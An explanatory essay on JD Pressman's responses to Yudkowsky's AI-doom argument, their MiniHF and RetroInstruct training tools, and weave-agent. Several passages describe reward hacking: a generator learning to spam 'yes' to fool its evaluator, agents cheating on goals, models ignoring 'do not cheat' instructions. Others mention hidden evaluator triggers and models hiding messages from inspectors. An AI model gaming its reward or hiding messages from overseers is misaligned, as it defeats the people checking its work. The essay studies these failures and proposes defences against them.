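# JD Pressman on Language Models, Alignment and AI Doom

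## Who JD Pressman is and the argument for AI doom they answer

John David Pressman, who publishes as JD Pressman, is a programmer and essayist. They write about language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe. They publish longer pieces on a personal website and on LessWrong (as "jdp"), a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and they post on X as @jd_pressman. Much of this writing is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped LessWrong and who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would very probably kill everyone. Pressman thinks language models have made alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend) easier than MIRI expected, but Pressman still takes several kinds of AI catastrophe seriously.

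Pressman wrote a long historical essay, "100 Years of Existential Risk", in 2021. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, they were telling people to write prompts so large that each one amounted to its own round of training. Pressman, whose name on the code-hosting site GitHub is JD-P, turned that idea into *MiniHF*, a tool for tuning language models at home. Their later code includes weave-agent, an AI agent that acts by writing Python programs, and a partial rewrite in 2026 of a standard image-file library with machine-checked proofs. Pressman also wrote a Wikipedia article on "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their fullest statement on AI risk is "Varieties of Doom" (November 2025), which followed a review of Yudkowsky's latest book. Pressman's programming informs the essays. For example, their discussion of how AI systems cheat on their goals draws on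 months spent trying to stop weave-agent from doing it.

### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky started MIRI in 2000 to build a superintelligence, according to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He soon came to fear superintelligence instead, and the organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, later took its present name. The core of the argument dates mostly from blog posts written between 2005 and 2008, long before there were capable chatbots.

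The argument for AI doom starts from Yudkowsky's claim that the space of possible minds is vast, and that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. People tend to read human traits into intelligence because they have only met one kind of highly intelligent mind. But an engineer who picks a design because it works has no reason to expect it to have human feelings.

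Greater intelligence would not supply the missing feelings either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Whatever its goal, a system that plans far ahead will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. This makes a strange goal dangerous to humans, who can switch the system off and are made of matter it could use.

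In "Value Is Fragile", Yudkowsky writes that a worthwhile future would contain sentient beings who have enjoyable and varied experiences, care about something besides their own pleasant feelings, and learn, discover and choose freely. His fragility of value thesis is that a future missing even one essential part would be worth almost nothing. A civilisation without boredom, for example, might find its single best moment and replay it forever. One LessWrong reader, commenting on "Varieties of Doom", disagreed, and thought trillions of identical beings replaying one blissful state would at least be better than nothing.

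The last piece of the argument is the intelligence explosion. An AI that is better than people at AI research can improve itself, the improved version is better still at the research, and the loop continues until one system is more capable than all humans combined. Collier says this is probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence. It also explains much of MIRI's pessimism, because in an explosion engineers get only one attempt to get a system's goals right, and that system is unlike any they have studied. If progress is gradual, they can notice that one system's goals have gone wrong and fix the next one.

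Yudkowsky has said that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagrees. Both have a point. A misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous however slowly it arrived, but without a fast takeoff it is much harder to defend near-certainty that nobody could correct the error in time.

### Two paperclip maximizers

The symbol of the argument for AI doom is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns all matter into something worthless because its goal contains nothing humans value. People use the name for two quite different stories.

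In the famous paperclip story, which Bostrom told in *Superintelligence* (2014), somebody builds a machine to make paperclips and it turns everything within reach into paperclips. The fault lies in the instruction, because the makers specified one goal and left out everything else they cared about. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested something similar in 2000: a superintelligence asked to solve a very hard mathematical problem might convert its makers and the rest of the solar system into a bigger computer. A better instruction would, in principle, prevent both disasters.

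Yudkowsky says he meant a different scenario, in which engineers train a system on a reward signal and the system then starts to improve itself. Its goal settles into a stable form that nobody chose and that grew out of the training signal, perhaps out of a counter on a graphics chip. The system rearranges the reachable universe to score as highly as possible by that goal, and what scores highest happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip. The scenario involves no factory, and a perfect instruction would not have helped, because training never made the instruction the system's goal.

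Pressman doubts that Yudkowsky had this version in mind from the start, and one reader replied that Bostrom coined the phrase. Pressman still regards the idea as Yudkowsky's main contribution to thinking about the future. Earlier writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined machines replacing humanity, but they assumed the machines would have minds something like ours. Before deep learning there was little reason to assume this. The closest thing to a toy general intelligence was a program that searched for high-scoring actions, which had no language and nothing recognisably human about it.

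### The argument in Pressman's words

Yudkowsky's own case runs to hundreds of thousands of words, in the essays known as the Sequences. In "Varieties of Doom" Pressman boils it down and updates it for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. They picture an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of two things: a policy, which predicts what comes next much as a language model predicts the next word, and a planner, which searches a branching tree of possible actions for a sequence that reaches a goal. Condensed a little, the premises are these:

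1. Human morality has a physical basis, and evolution put it there by selecting among the genes of individual humans.
2. Intelligence and kindness are correlated in humans, but that is a fact about our species. Some people are intelligent and unkind.
3. Prediction does not bring kindness with it, since developers can train unkind language models. Nor does search, since programs play superhuman chess and Go with no notion of kindness at all.
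4. Kindness came to humans through kin selection and social life, which an AI does not have in the same way. Unless some other process puts kindness in, the agent will be unkind, or at least unkind whenever kindness doesn't get the planner what it is searching for.
5. A kind policy is not enough, because a sufficiently committed search can steer it into improbable, unkind outcomes.
6. A more intelligent system is mostly one with a more accurate predictor and a deeper, better search. Anyone who wants superintelligence will therefore search very deeply for outcomes that match some internal representation of the goal.
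7. The deeper the search, the more it overfits to accidental features of that representation, until the results override the kind policy.

Pressman concludes that an aligned AGI needs kindness in the policy and a way to measure how much optimization pressure the search puts on the goal representation and how much the representation can withstand. When the search is about to diverge from what people meant, the system should back off and learn more about what they want before continuing. This must keep working on questions where humans can no longer give useful feedback. Pressman says nobody has written down a plausible plan for this, or at least nobody has brought one to general attention. Without such a plan, the default is an agent that is unkind in pursuit of something humans would regard as nonsense.

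The argument depends mostly on the claim about search depth. Pressman gives no formula for it, but a simple statistical model shows why it is plausible and where it could fail. Let a plan's score be S = V + E, where V is the plan's real value and E is the error in the goal representation. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans will usually get something decent. A planner that compares ten billion is choosing from the extreme tail of the distribution. If huge errors are more common there than huge real values, the top plan's score comes almost entirely from E, and its V may be no better than average. If the errors stay small, deeper search keeps finding better plans. Whether the argument holds therefore depends a good deal on how accurate a learned representation of human values remains under deeper search, which people can test.

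Pressman's version of the argument leaves out two traditional premises. It does not include an intelligence explosion, and Pressman calls the vast space of possible minds a red herring, because a planner could still have a worthless goal even if every AI learned the same picture of the world. This makes the argument harder to refute than the original, since neither gradual progress nor similarities between AI systems would disprove it. Pressman still doubts that the first AGIs will be paperclip maximizers, largely because of what language models have turned out to be like.

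### From Korzybski to the extropians

"100 Years of Existential Risk" begins with the First World War, a generation before the atomic bomb, where histories of existential risk usually begin. Pressman argues that the war already raised the question of existential risk, because Bostrom's definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Before the war, the financier Jan Bloch had written six volumes arguing that a general European war would be suicidal and concluding that it would therefore never happen.

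Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman injured in that war, published *Manhood of Humanity* in 1921. Pressman knows of no earlier book that analyses existential risks as a general category and looks for their root causes. Korzybski called humans "time-binders" because they pass knowledge from one generation to the next. He thought science advances geometrically, while law and other institutions advance arithmetically. Starting from one, a quantity that doubles at each step reaches 1,024 after ten steps, while a quantity that grows by one reaches 11. Korzybski believed that such a gap builds up strain until violence forces the institutions to catch up, which was no longer a tolerable way to update them after 1918.

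Korzybski's remedy was General Semantics, a movement meant to make social progress as efficient as scientific progress. *The Scientific Philosophy of General Semantics* (2009) describes the field as a philosophy with uses for "the man and woman in the street", and Korzybski's main achievement as a theory of human evaluation built from many disciplines. This fits Pressman's comparison of the movement to LessWrong, another attempt to teach ordinary people to think better. Pressman mostly claims a shared spirit rather than direct influence. General Semantics petered out within a few decades of Korzybski's death in 1950.

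Pressman then traces the theme of exponential growth through the atomic scientists of 1946 and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed machines that build things atom by atom, and warned that self-copying ones might consume the planet. He expected narrow AI to help create this nanotechnology, which would supply the cheap computing needed for AGI. The 2021 essay treats a 1959 lecture by physicist Richard Feynman as Drexler's blueprint. Pressman revised that in 2026, after learning that Drexler began the research in 1977 and found the lecture only while looking up references for a 1981 paper.

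Drexler's readers included the extropians, a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s, led by Max More, that favoured open-ended growth in intelligence, lifespan and technology. The movement was also libertarian, and Pressman jokes that its goals included abolishing death and taxes. Yudkowsky joined the extropian mailing list and decided that its members were avoiding the dangers of nanotechnology because those dangers conflicted with their politics. He founded his own list, SL4, for people willing to follow strange ideas to their conclusions. He expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, so he wanted a superintelligence built first to prevent it, and he assumed that anything so intelligent would also be good. After giving up that assumption, he came to see superintelligent AI as the threat, expecting it to arrive before nanotechnology and then use nanotechnology to kill everyone.

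Collier independently confirms the turn from building superintelligence to fearing it. Pressman's wider outline also holds up. Existential risk studies formed in the 2000s out of a transhumanist outlook, then grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. But Pressman dates the Soviet collapse to 1989 instead of 1991 and wrongly calls Yudkowsky a physicist.

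Yudkowsky himself corrected another point, which bears on the doom argument. In his story "That Alien Message", humans discover that dim-witted aliens are simulating them, and break out. Pressman's summary says the humans then consume the aliens without a shred of empathy. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't happen in the story, and that writing it that way would wrongly suggest he thinks every mind has to be uncaring. He claims instead that humans happen to be kind and that an AI would not be kind by default.

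### A theory of salvation

By 2025 Pressman was asking why people find the argument so compelling. They answer that LessWrong outcompeted New Atheism and the older transhumanism because it offered an entire worldview with strong moral content. In their reading, it fulfilled More's dream of a materialist substitute for religion that "doesn't vanish on reflection", and the wish to defeat death drives it. In his novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky imagines humanity's descendants among the stars weeping when they learn that death ever existed.

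In such a worldview, the intelligence explosion could kill everyone but is also the only thing that could save them, and every middling outcome looks like a slide towards one extreme or the other. Pressman's best evidence for this double role is "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about how competition forces people to sacrifice everything they value. Alexander's way out is a single AI, on humanity's side and so far ahead of the rest of civilisation that it can suppress competition permanently.

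Then AI turned out to depend more on capital and computing power than on a few brilliant people in a basement. Pressman thinks this took away the rescue the movement had hoped for and left its members facing ordinary old age again, which would explain some of their dread. MIRI's founder did set out to build the saviour, which supports the claim that the movement hoped for one. The claim that losing this hope caused dread is guesswork about other people's feelings. It also can't explain concern about AI in general, because many of the researchers Collier describes fear an AI takeover but never believed in an intelligence explosion. And a belief that comforts or frightens people may still be true, so the premises still need an answer.

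Pressman read Yudkowsky's Sequences as a teenager, and on rereading his Harry Potter novel decided that it was a masterpiece and his real magnum opus. They even accept his short description of a good future, "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", as about the right test. But they no longer believe the picture of the world that came with it. They argue that Bayesian reasoning never amounted to much as a practical craft, and that the hope of making the public saner arrived just as Facebook was about to make people less sane. AI also did not shoot past human level in half a minute. Someone who absorbed the worldview over thousands of pages will not drop it because of one counterargument, so Pressman argues against its parts one at a time.

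Collier, also a rationalist, has a similar complaint about the parts of the argument that concern AI. Yudkowsky reached his conclusions when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and he kept them after neural networks trained on human writing became the main approach.

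## MiniHF: training a language model with its own judgments

Pressman built MiniHF, an open-source tool for tuning language models, in 2023. It runs on a user's own computer or a rented graphics card, and lets a model grade its own writing against a list of principles and then learn from the grades. This provides a small practical test of a central worry in the argument for AI doom, that a learned representation of a goal may fail when a system optimises hard for it.

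### Inventing the document

MiniHF starts from a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet tuned for instructions or values. Given the opening of a document, it writes a likely continuation. It may follow a bare question with another question, because many documents do. The user therefore has to think of a document that would contain the answer and write its opening. Someone who wants to know how a lock works might write the start of a page from a locksmith's manual.

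Pressman calls these models "literature simulators". A base model will continue a document that doesn't exist, such as the autobiography of an invented person or the output of software that nobody wrote, as long as it can predict the pattern. But a prompt can only draw on what the model already learned in training. In the project's README, Pressman suggests writing examples of the invented document and training the model on them, so that what began as a prompt becomes a model trained to write that kind of document.

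In 2023, language models small enough to run at home were often too weak to be useful, but because their output is partly random, they sometimes wrote a good passage by luck. An existing tool called Loom used this by generating several short continuations, letting the user pick one, and generating the next batch from there. Pressman thought this worked but tired users out, because they had to keep comparing passages and tracking a growing tree of alternatives. MiniHF offers the same manual branching in a web page and adds a second model that can choose for the user.

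### The generator and the evaluator

A user begins by collecting their own writing or saved MiniHF sessions in which they chose between branches. Pressman recommends writing the first drafts by hand, since an untuned model doesn't yet write in the intended style.

MiniHF then tunes a generator, the model that writes, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A would have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A.

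Even this can overfit on a small dataset, meaning the model memorises the user's pages instead of learning their style. If the user supplies less than about 10 megabytes, MiniHF mixes in text from RedPajama, a large public training dataset. Ten megabytes is well over a million words of English, so most individual writers would need the extra text.

The evaluator is a separate LoRA on a base model. It serves as a reward model, which scores outputs to guide search or training. Pressman lists tuning the evaluator on the user's own data among MiniHF's features, but says further down the README that this doesn't work yet. In that version, users conveyed their taste to the evaluator mainly through how they worded their questions.

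### Turning a yes or no into a score

The evaluator reads a prompt, a response and a question about them, along with an instruction to answer only yes or no. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment (a token) a raw score called a logit. MiniHF takes the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a probability:

P(yes) = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

In an invented example, the evaluator gives "yes" a logit of 2.0 and "no" a logit of 0.5. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so P(yes) = 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. Logits of 5.0 and 3.5 would give the same result, because only the gap between them matters. The formula also leaves out all other words, so the result can look confident even when the evaluator gives "perhaps" a much higher logit than either "yes" or "no".

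The sample question in the README is whether a story is becoming, or has become, a wedding party. The instructions tell the evaluator to answer no if the response isn't a story or if the question looks like a trick, evidently because Pressman expected some cheating.

Early versions of MiniHF instead attached a small scoring layer to Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained it on the user's ratings. The scores became useful only after many ratings. Pressman concluded that it makes more sense to use the values already implicit in a language model than to build a reward model from scratch. A general model that can already follow instructions needs fewer ratings, and the user can give it a new task by rewording the question.

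Pressman also compares this with the way people learn what others want, mostly without instruction. They argue that people first learn to recognise sentiment, then learn what is good or bad for others by watching them, for instance when somebody stubs a toe, and finally connect this to their own feelings. The comparison is weakest at the last step, because a language model has never had a bodily injury. The practical reasons are stronger, and later practice supports them. According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, developers have built specialised judge models, but leading general models are good enough for most work.

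According to the same chapter, human preference ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI ratings are consistent but more biased. Collecting more ratings averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, which a model can learn to exploit during training. AI judges also tend to favour their own writing, which is a particular concern if the writer and the judge come from the same base model. Many developers therefore send difficult or sensitive cases to people and use AI for most of the rating.

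### Searching with Weave

Once a model can score a passage, a program can use the score to choose between branches. MiniHF's search algorithm, Weave, does this in a loop:

1. Weave expands a branch by having the generator write several possible continuations.
2. The evaluator scores each continuation.
3. Weave passes the scores back up the tree, so that an opening gets credit for what follows from it.
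4. It selects the most promising branches and expands them in turn.

Looking ahead can change which opening Weave ranks higher. Suppose one opening scores 0.7 and its two continuations score 0.3 and 0.4, while another opening scores 0.6 and its continuations score 0.8 and 0.9. A program that scored only the openings would pick the first. Averaging each opening with its continuations gives 0.47 and 0.77, so Weave would rank the second higher. Averaging also lets Weave assemble texts longer than the evaluator can process at once.

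Weave closely resembles Tree of Thoughts, a method from Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which a language model explores and evaluates several lines of reasoning. Pressman says MiniHF's developers hadn't read that paper when they designed Weave, and that many people seemed to be having the same ideas at once. His account is plausible, since tree search was already standard in game-playing programs and language models had just become good enough to act as judges.

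### Learning from a written constitution

Weave improves a model's output without changing the model. For lasting changes, MiniHF uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgments replace human ratings as the training signal. The user writes a "constitution", a list of principles phrased as yes/no questions, each with a weight. The sample constitution describes a character called Hermes. Its principles include whether a response shows Hermes's scholarship and wisdom (weight 1.0) and whether Hermes keeps unruly "subagents" in line (weight 0.7).

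MiniHF takes a prompt from a list, and the generator writes a response of up to about 256 tokens. The evaluator answers the constitution's questions about the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The evaluator stays frozen during training. Otherwise, training could lower the standard for scoring, and responses that met the lower standard could then lower it further.

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the generator doesn't give up sensible English for a higher score. The standard quantity to maximise is

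R = score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's predictions have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. If tuning has made a particular response about 7.4 times as likely as before, that response adds about 2 to the estimate of KL, because the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. The README's sample command sets a "KL weight" of 1.0, though Pressman doesn't write out the exact reward there.

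Pressman credits Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, as the blueprint for MiniHF's training. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as being more supportive of life and liberty. MiniHF uses a simpler approach and evaluates each response separately, so a response can score well without being better than the alternatives, as long as the evaluator answers yes.

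### The model that said yes

The generator learned to do that. Pressman warns in the README that a model trained too long with RLAIF ends up just saying "yes".

The evaluator processes the response before predicting its own answer, and language models tend to repeat recent words. A response full of "yes" therefore raises the logit for "yes", whatever the question was. Freezing the evaluator doesn't fix this, because the weakness was there from the start. A drift penalty discourages repeating "yes", but the repetition still increases the total reward if it raises the score by more than the penalty subtracts.

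This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Pressman also calls it Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It fits the premise in the doom argument that hard optimisation overfits to accidental features of the goal representation. The evaluator could judge ordinary prose but not the strange text that training produced. The failure was harmless and obvious to anyone who read the output, and it came from a crude evaluator, so it is weak evidence of how a much better one would do.

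A partial fix would be to mix in questions where the right answer is no, since a model that spams "yes" would lose points on them. Pressman's constitution format allows this because it records the desired answer to each principle. In 2024 they suggested randomly swapping the meanings of yes and no for a related purpose, to make it harder to plant a hidden trigger in an evaluator.

### RetroInstruct

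Pressman later decided that RLAIF was the wrong method for much of what they wanted. In *RetroInstruct*, written as JD-P, they explain that they built a version of the training loop that saved every text, so that they could repeat the updates on a fresh copy of the model. Nearly all the computing went into writing and grading the texts rather than learning from them. They concluded that RLAIF was a way of making synthetic data, and often a poor one. To teach a model a conversation format, for example, it makes little sense to let it generate 256 tokens freely and then ask a vague question about whether it followed the format. A program can check the format exactly and discard every text that fails.

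Reinforcement learning can also only reward behaviour that occurs, so grading responses doesn't help if none of them contains anything like what the user wants. Pressman had presented RLAIF as a way to start from a base model with no training data. They now pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic had first tuned their models on examples of following instructions, and joked that fancy reinforcement learning was mostly "costly signaling" of its authors' intelligence.

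RetroInstruct, an unfinished but partly published dataset, follows from this change of mind. Many open models were trained on text written by ChatGPT, which usually breaks the provider's terms, and Pressman wanted data that anyone could use. The main technique is backtranslation, which produces the answer first and the question afterwards. A model given the fact that the sky is blue, for example, writes the question "What color is the sky?" Given a good essay with a permissive licence, it writes an outline, then a prompt based on the outline. Reversing these steps gives an example of how to get from a prompt to an outline to a human-written essay.

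Pressman argues that a model can learn from its own output, despite the objection that it must already know whatever it writes. He says that a model can do more with search, tools and careful prompts than it can in a single attempt, and that training on the results makes the better performance routine. Filtering can keep mistakes from piling up. For example, if a model writes a hundred bad mathematical proofs for every good one, a proof checker can discard the bad ones so that the model trains only on correct proofs.

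This answer is convincing for mathematics, where the checker doesn't make mistakes. Most of what people care about in prose has no such checker, and the "yes" failure showed what can happen when the judge is another language model. Pressman's solution is to break vague questions into easier ones. A model that can't reliably tell whether a scene conveys rage might still be able to tell whether someone in it destroys something. Simple programs can also produce practice questions with known answers, such as how many characters a text contains. Pressman expected skill at these questions to carry over to subjective ones, but had not measured whether it did.

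Pressman also sees a safety benefit. People can read training data but can't easily read a model's weights, so an AI that helps to improve itself should produce data for people to inspect wherever possible. A model might hide messages in the text, so Pressman suggests having a weaker model paraphrase it to remove them. Inspection would still miss text that looks harmless but teaches the model something bad.

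### From MiniHF to weave-agent

MiniHF's GitHub repository has 236 commits (saved rounds of changes) but no packaged releases, and the project has a chat server for its users. The READMEs for MiniHF and RetroInstruct describe methods but include no measured comparison with ordinary tuning, so the case that these methods work well rests mostly on Pressman's own experience. Pressman went on to use both Weave and the yes/no evaluator in weave-agent, their Python-writing agent.

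Pressman sketched its planner in May 2024, in the *Weave Agent Specification* on the JD-P account. Each step of a plan has an action, what the agent expects to see, and questions that test whether the step worked. For a project to build a dataset of pictures made from text characters, the questions include whether the finished file contains such pictures and whether the work would cost more than $1,000. The agent first asks the language model whether the plan would pass, and repairs the plan if the answer is no. Then it carries out each step and uses the same questions to check the real results. Pressman already listed resistance to Goodharting among the requirements for aligning such an agent, along with good representations of human values and a disposition not to propose unethical actions in the first place.

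By December 2024 the agent was running. In a log of a run with a six-hour time limit, JD-P (2024) explains that earlier versions kept their tasks on a shared board, which the agent didn't update unless prompted. It also tended to mark tasks as finished too early, so Pressman added tests it had to pass first. In the newer design, the agent hands parts of a job to subagents, much as a program calls a function, and each subagent must return a result in a specified form. Weave still chose between drafts of the agent's code, with up to 16 continuations per expansion and a lookahead of up to three steps.

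Pressman concluded in 2025, after a long effort to stop weave-agent's reward hacking, that many cheating strategies begin as tics, before the model has anything like a plan to cheat. The model that spams "yes" first repeats the word only occasionally. The evaluator rewards the repetition a little, training strengthens it, and each small step earns slightly more reward than the last. Penalising the tic early can remove this gradual path, so the full strategy never develops.

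Pressman calls this only a "baby gate". It works on a model that starts cheating by accident, but a capable planner could see that fooling the evaluator is the easiest way to a high score, even if it never had the tic. Fixing the problem early leaves time to teach the model something better. Pressman would start with tasks whose results a program can check, so that the model learns that cheating ruins its own plans.

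## Why Pressman thinks language models make alignment easier

In *Varieties of Doom* Pressman lists eight ways later events undercut the worldview of Yudkowsky's Sequences. Some concern rationality more than AI. For example, Pressman thinks no systematic method of winning at life can exist, because most contests people care about have opponents who adapt. Others bear directly on alignment. AI systems understand ordinary language long before they are superintelligent, and different systems have turned out fairly alike. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, also put a complete "ghost" into the machine in the way Yudkowsky had said was impossible.

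Pressman's case that alignment has become easier has four parts:

1. Models understand what people mean while developers can still change the models' goals.
2. Models that learn from data about the same world form similar concepts.
3. Humans learn most of their values from a small innate set of rewards, so a machine could learn comparable ones.
4. Reward hacking appears so early that developers must solve it before general agents will work.

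Pressman says alignment has gone from basically impossible, even in principle, to "merely tricky", but doesn't believe in "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary training will produce good values without special effort.

### Understanding a goal and having it

Pressman's argument about understanding set off a long dispute over a passage in the section "Malignant Failure Modes" of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines programmers who tell an AI to make people happy. The AI does so by reducing them to an endless recording of one drugged, digitised moment. An imagined reader objects that a superintelligence would surely know nobody meant this. Bostrom answers that it may well know, but would still pursue happiness as the code defines it, not as the programmers meant it.

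Pressman quoted the answer as evidence that Bostrom didn't expect AIs to understand people's goals before becoming superintelligent. A LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom grants in the same passage that the AI would understand these goals, and the chatbots the reader consulted agreed. Pressman replied that the issue was timing. In Bostrom's scenario, programmers have to write the goal before the AI exists, in a programming language that has no term for happiness. The AI learns what happiness is later, when it is already protecting the goal it has.

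Other parts of the book support this reading. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a LessWrong essay, quotes Bostrom's account of the "value-loading problem", in which a definition of happiness must ultimately be expressed in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom adds that programmers can't wait until the AI easily understands them, because by then it will resist changes to its values. Pressman was right about the book's argument but picked a poor sentence to prove it. They eventually stated the claim more clearly, saying that developers can now get good, nuanced representations of concepts like happiness at the start of training.

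One reader still objected to the word "misunderstand", because a network at the start of training is close to a random program and has no mind to misunderstand anything. Another answered that in practice developers train the predictor first, then shape its behaviour with a small change. This is a good answer to Bostrom's timing problem, because the starting point that matters is then a base model that already represents what happiness means.

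Understanding human values doesn't settle whether a model will care about them. As another reader pointed out, Bostrom wrote about loading values into an AI, not understanding them, so early understanding contradicts him only if training can turn it into the right goals. Nobody can yet extract a model's exact concept of human values and make another system pursue it. A cruder method is to train on a model's judgments about written principles, as MiniHF does. Tuning on human feedback also helps. *Alignment is proven tractable* gives the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

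A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. In a 2025 test by METR, which evaluates AI models, reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. The rate was also 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. The differences between prompts may be due to chance, but neither request lowered the rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a MIRI report, reprints these figures and describes newer models that refer to such an instruction in their reasoning and then ignore it.

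A model that can cite a rule while breaking it probably understands the rule, so Bostrom's distinction applies to present models, which are well short of superintelligence. Pressman's reworded claim still holds, because it only concerns whether developers have a usable concept.

### Do models learn the same concepts?

Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Pressman replies with the hypothesis of convergent representations, that different large models learn similar internal features because they learn from data about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) explains why this might happen. A photograph and a sentence about the same scene are both partial records of one reality. Models that handle more data and tasks have to capture more of that reality, so their representations should grow more alike. According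 to the paper, models with different senses may still never match completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Pressman's main evidence is that researchers can translate one model's embeddings into another's without any matched examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Translating them is a little like lining up two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of its towns, and it works only if the two models' embeddings form similar patterns.

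A reader doubted that the result applies to the largest systems. The models in that study had fewer than a billion parameters, and leading models were trained with 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing. The reader also questioned the reported cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.92. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles, so these figures correspond to angles of about 41 and 23 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the match is not accidental. But it probably loses detail, which matters if a planner searches hard for whatever scores highest on one of these concepts.

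Models could also agree with each other and still think nothing like people. The usual evidence for this is adversarial examples, images with a faint pattern of noise that makes a classifier label an apple as a dog, a mistake no person would make. An attacker finds the pattern by calculating how to change each pixel to raise the score for "dog".

Pressman cites two defences that make the mistakes look more human. Aleksander Madry and colleagues train a network on attacked images. For each image x with label y, they search for the small change δ that does the most harm, then adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the loss L that results:

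min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here ε caps the size of the change, and E is the average over the training images. After this training, noise that makes the network misclassify a handwritten digit tends to make it look like a different digit to people too. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan instead combine the predictions of several layers of a pretrained network and give it each image at several resolutions. When they applied this to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, changing an image step by step to fit a caption produced a recognisable picture instead of noise. Pressman acknowledges that neither method fully solves the problem.

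One reader drew nearly the opposite lesson from Fort's work. Ordinary vision models share enough with human vision to be useful, but a little optimisation brings out features that people don't share. The same attack often works on many models, so part of what they have in common may be non-human. Human-like concepts emerge when engineers make the model give consistent answers to sharp and blurred versions of an image.

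The resemblance to human vision isn't automatic. The doom argument predicts that a search will exploit accidental features of a representation, and an adversarial attack is a small example of this. But the defences against these attacks show that engineers can measure how much search a representation withstands, and increase that amount. Pressman's conditions for an aligned AGI include such a measurement.

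Another reader raised the problem of personality. According to an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, repeating the reinforcement learning on the same data with a different random seed gives a model a slightly different personality. Pressman answered that reinforcement learning converges less than pretraining, the initial training on a giant dataset. The model learns from its own random outputs, so chance differences early in training can reinforce themselves, and training can get stuck on different solutions. A comment in the same thread pointed out that, if so, convergence becomes less likely to apply to AGI as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computing. A reader who cited xAI's presentation said that share had already reached half for the company's Grok 4.

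Bad habits also spread more readily in some models than in others. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, describes fine-tuning two families of models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to cheat from one problem to another much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. Two models can evidently have similar concepts but different dispositions.

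Pressman concedes that convergence doesn't determine an AI's goal. A company with enough hardware could combine a strong predictor with a deep search and give the search a stupid goal. Convergence doesn't rule out the paperclip maximizer, but it gives engineers more dependable concepts for specifying a better goal. Pressman suspects that human brains depend on something similar.

### Where human values come from

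Pressman blames some of the confusion about values on von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky uses to think about AI preferences. Suppose somebody prefers a holiday in the mountains to one in a city, and the city to staying at home. They can have the city for certain, or a gamble that gives them the mountains with probability p and home otherwise. If they are indifferent when p is 0.7, the mountains can have a utility of 1, home 0 and the city 0.7. A person whose choices satisfy a few axioms then acts as if maximising expected utility:

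EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its utility. One reason to accept the axioms is that breaking them can lose a person money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap to an option they prefer, and end up poorer with the option they started with.

Pressman objects that the classic theory can't represent boredom, or a person who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. This is unfair, because the axioms don't restrict what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be a whole sequence of seasons. A person can give "winter, then summer" a utility of 1 and "winter, then more winter" a utility of 0.4 without breaking any axiom.

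Pressman credits a later theory by the statistician Leonard Savage with fixing the problem. But Savage's standard axioms also require a consequence to have the same value in every state of the world, so the season has to be part of the consequence's description. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows this too.

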